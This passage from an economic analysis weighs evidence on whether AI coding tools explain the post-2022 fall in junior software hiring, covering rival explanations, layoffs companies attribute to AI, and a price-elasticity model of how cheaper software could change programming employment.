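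Pay has changed much less than hiring. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of what many software companies pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a graduate has to offer, but makes experience more valuable. Using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, they found that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude, not in those where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This pattern was weaker among older workers. These findings fit the explanation well, but occupations that are easy to automate may also differ in other ways.

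The last two years look less alarming in job advertisements. Crane and Soto report that postings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, were mostly flat from 2024, and had recently begun to rise slightly as of March 2026. Most of the fall therefore came before developers had coding agents, when the main tools were autocomplete and chatbots.

Students may respond to such news by avoiding computer science, but enrolment is a poor predictor of the future of programming jobs. The specialist who told an Israeli newspaper in 1987 that programming had no future also pointed to falling interest among American students, but the number of programmers later grew.

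### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax rules

Several other things happened to software companies in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, which made it more expensive to finance growth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation usually reacts to interest rates, the decline among young workers hardly changed. This isn't conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. But the gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall, which interest rates alone can't easily explain.

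Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Employment at software publishers grew by about 10% a year from early 2020 until ChatGPT came out, and then stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that employment in the industries that use the most coders is about what one would expect from its growth before the pandemic. Over-hiring could therefore explain much of the slowdown in those industries. It is a weaker explanation for why coders did worse than their colleagues in the same industry, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular.

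Young workers' jobs show a similar pattern. Their employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic boom. Relative employment has since fallen about 30 points, to about 17 points below its level in 2018 and 2019. A correction should have ended in late 2022, when the boom had been undone, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

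Tax rules also changed in 2022. Companies had to spread deductions for research and development over several years instead of taking them at once. Software development usually counts as research, so hiring a developer became more expensive in the short run. Studies disagree about whether companies cut their research as a result. The slowdown that Crane and Soto found also appears in industries with few coders, where the rule should matter less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found their gap when they left out technology companies and computer occupations. That shows that something besides the tax rule affected young office workers, though the rule may still have affected programmers.

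Critics of the payroll study have proposed further explanations. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work accounts for much of the decline in junior hiring, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for remote work changed their estimate only a little, and think the disagreement comes from different data. Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT. Rodgers and Kassens blame a labor market in which companies neither hire nor fire much, which is hardest on people who don't have a job yet.

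Education is a more serious problem for the study. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated decline in the most exposed group from 18% to 9%, and makes it only marginally significant. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at what people learn at university, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these two explanations, because none of the least exposed occupations consists mainly of graduates.

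The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in ADP's data but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, though, the gap was 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. Those sectors employ many software developers, so the difficulty for young people there is probably real. There is good evidence that AI contributed to it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

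### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies make the clearest statements about AI and jobs, but these are also the hardest to trust. In February 2026, Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made it possible to work with smaller teams. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who turned down a 75% raise and left the company, reported seeing "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

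In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65% of the company's new code. But Snap had lost money every year since 2017, and an activist investor had been demanding cuts. About 150 of the jobs were in a single division, which works on augmented reality, and they covered many kinds of work. If coding agents had been the reason, Snap would probably have cut programmers throughout the company.

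Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May, at the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management.

Narayanan and Kapoor call blaming AI for ordinary cuts "AI washing". In one survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. Their examples show that these companies had other reasons to cut jobs, but a business that needs to save money may also choose to cut programmers because it believes the remaining ones can manage with AI. Neither the founder's nor one employee's impression of productivity at Block is a measurement.

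Some companies cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. Crane and Soto note that such companies may also freeze hiring, since hiring people and then dismissing them is expensive. So AI can reduce employment before it makes anyone more productive. If the expected gains don't arrive, companies will have to start hiring again.

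To collect better information, New York added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" to its mass-layoff reporting form in March 2025, with a menu for naming the technology, such as AI. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first full year checked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had, in a notice covering 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state over that period.

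These returns are weak evidence that AI has had little effect. A company decides for itself whether technology caused a layoff, and it may expect only trouble from telling a regulator so, even if it tells investors. It is also unclear whether companies should tick the box for cuts made in anticipation of AI, because no technology has yet taken over the work. Most importantly, the form covers only layoffs. If companies adjust mainly by not hiring, few would tick the box even if AI were keeping beginners out of the profession.

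### How cheaper software could create jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software engineers to stay strong and perhaps grow, because people will want much more software when it costs less. Whether this extra demand for software is enough to increase employment depends on the *price elasticity of demand* (e), which measures how strongly the amount people buy responds to price.

Suppose programmers become A times as productive and the price of software falls in proportion, to 1/A of what it was. People then buy A^e times as much software, while each program takes 1/A as much labor. The labor needed changes by a factor of

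A^e × 1/A = A^(e − 1)

If productivity doubles and prices halve, the labor needed to make software is multiplied by 2^(e − 1), where e is the price elasticity of demand. If e is 1.5, people buy 2.83 times as much software, and making it takes 41% more labor. If e is 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much, and making it takes 29% less labor. If e is 1, the labor needed stays the same.

| Price elasticity | Productivity up 1.2 times | Productivity doubled | Productivity up 10 times |
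|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% fewer jobs | 29% fewer | 68% fewer |
| 1 | no change | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | 10% more jobs | 41% more | 216% more |

The relevant measure of productivity is finished software, not code. Developers who worked alongside agents published about 1.2 times as many releases, so the first column shows the changes to expect from the tools of 2025. Interest rates or a wave of over-hiring could easily hide changes that small.

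Tim O'Reilly guessed that the uses of software would grow twentyfold while productivity rose tenfold, which implies an e of about 1.3. If uses grew only fivefold, e would be about 0.7.

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Crane and Soto give a number for e. Narayanan and Kapoor call demand for software highly elastic, and point out that the number of US programmers grew from almost none around 1950 to millions while software became much cheaper to make. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. But over the same decades, computers became faster and cheaper, and the internet created new uses for programs. Both changes would have increased demand for software even if its price had stayed the same, so this history isn't enough to estimate e.

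The elasticity probably differs between kinds of software. New phone apps compete for people's limited attention, which may be why the recent surge in new apps hasn't increased total use. Narayanan and Kapoor see more room for growth inside companies, where many tasks still have no software. The online shop might never have paid for a program to predict which parcels customers will return, but would want one if it cost a tenth as much.

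Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to respond strongly in the long run, once businesses have developed new products and reorganized their work. The slowdown since 2022 is therefore compatible with more jobs later, but also with an elasticity below 1, and a few years of data aren't enough to tell which is right.

Bank tellers are an encouraging precedent. Cash machines took over much of their work, yet the number of US tellers stayed roughly flat for decades after 1980. Crane and Soto calculate that there would have been far more tellers if tellers had remained the same share of bank employees. The machines reduced the number of tellers per branch, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Changes in banking regulation also contributed to this growth.

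### When AI replaces the labor itself

The formula assumes that software companies pass all their savings on to customers. If productivity doubles but the price falls by only a quarter, sales rise by 54% even with an elasticity of 1.5, so companies need 23% less labor. This could happen if companies keep the difference as profit or spend it on AI.

The formula also assumes that programmers do the same share of the work as before, only faster. If AI takes over some of their work, the labor in each program can fall much more than the price. Suppose AI does most of the work, so that each program takes a tenth as much human time, but the price only halves because the rest of it pays for computing. With e at 1.5, people buy 2.83 times as much software, but the human labor needed still falls by 72%. If agents needed no human help, there would be no programming jobs, however much software people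 wanted.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect programming jobs to disappear, because they think people will still decide what to build and answer for the result. Automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator. But other occupations, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting what they produced. Similarly, Chegg, a homework-help company, has laid off workers because students now ask AI instead. Demand for programmers could also fall if AI agents deliver results directly and people need fewer programs.

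More work on software also doesn't have to mean more jobs for programmers. A lawyer might build legal software with an agent, and an accountant might build the shop's refund reports. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will become common. If it does, official statistics would still count these people as lawyers and accountants, so the programming occupation could shrink while more people than ever made programs.
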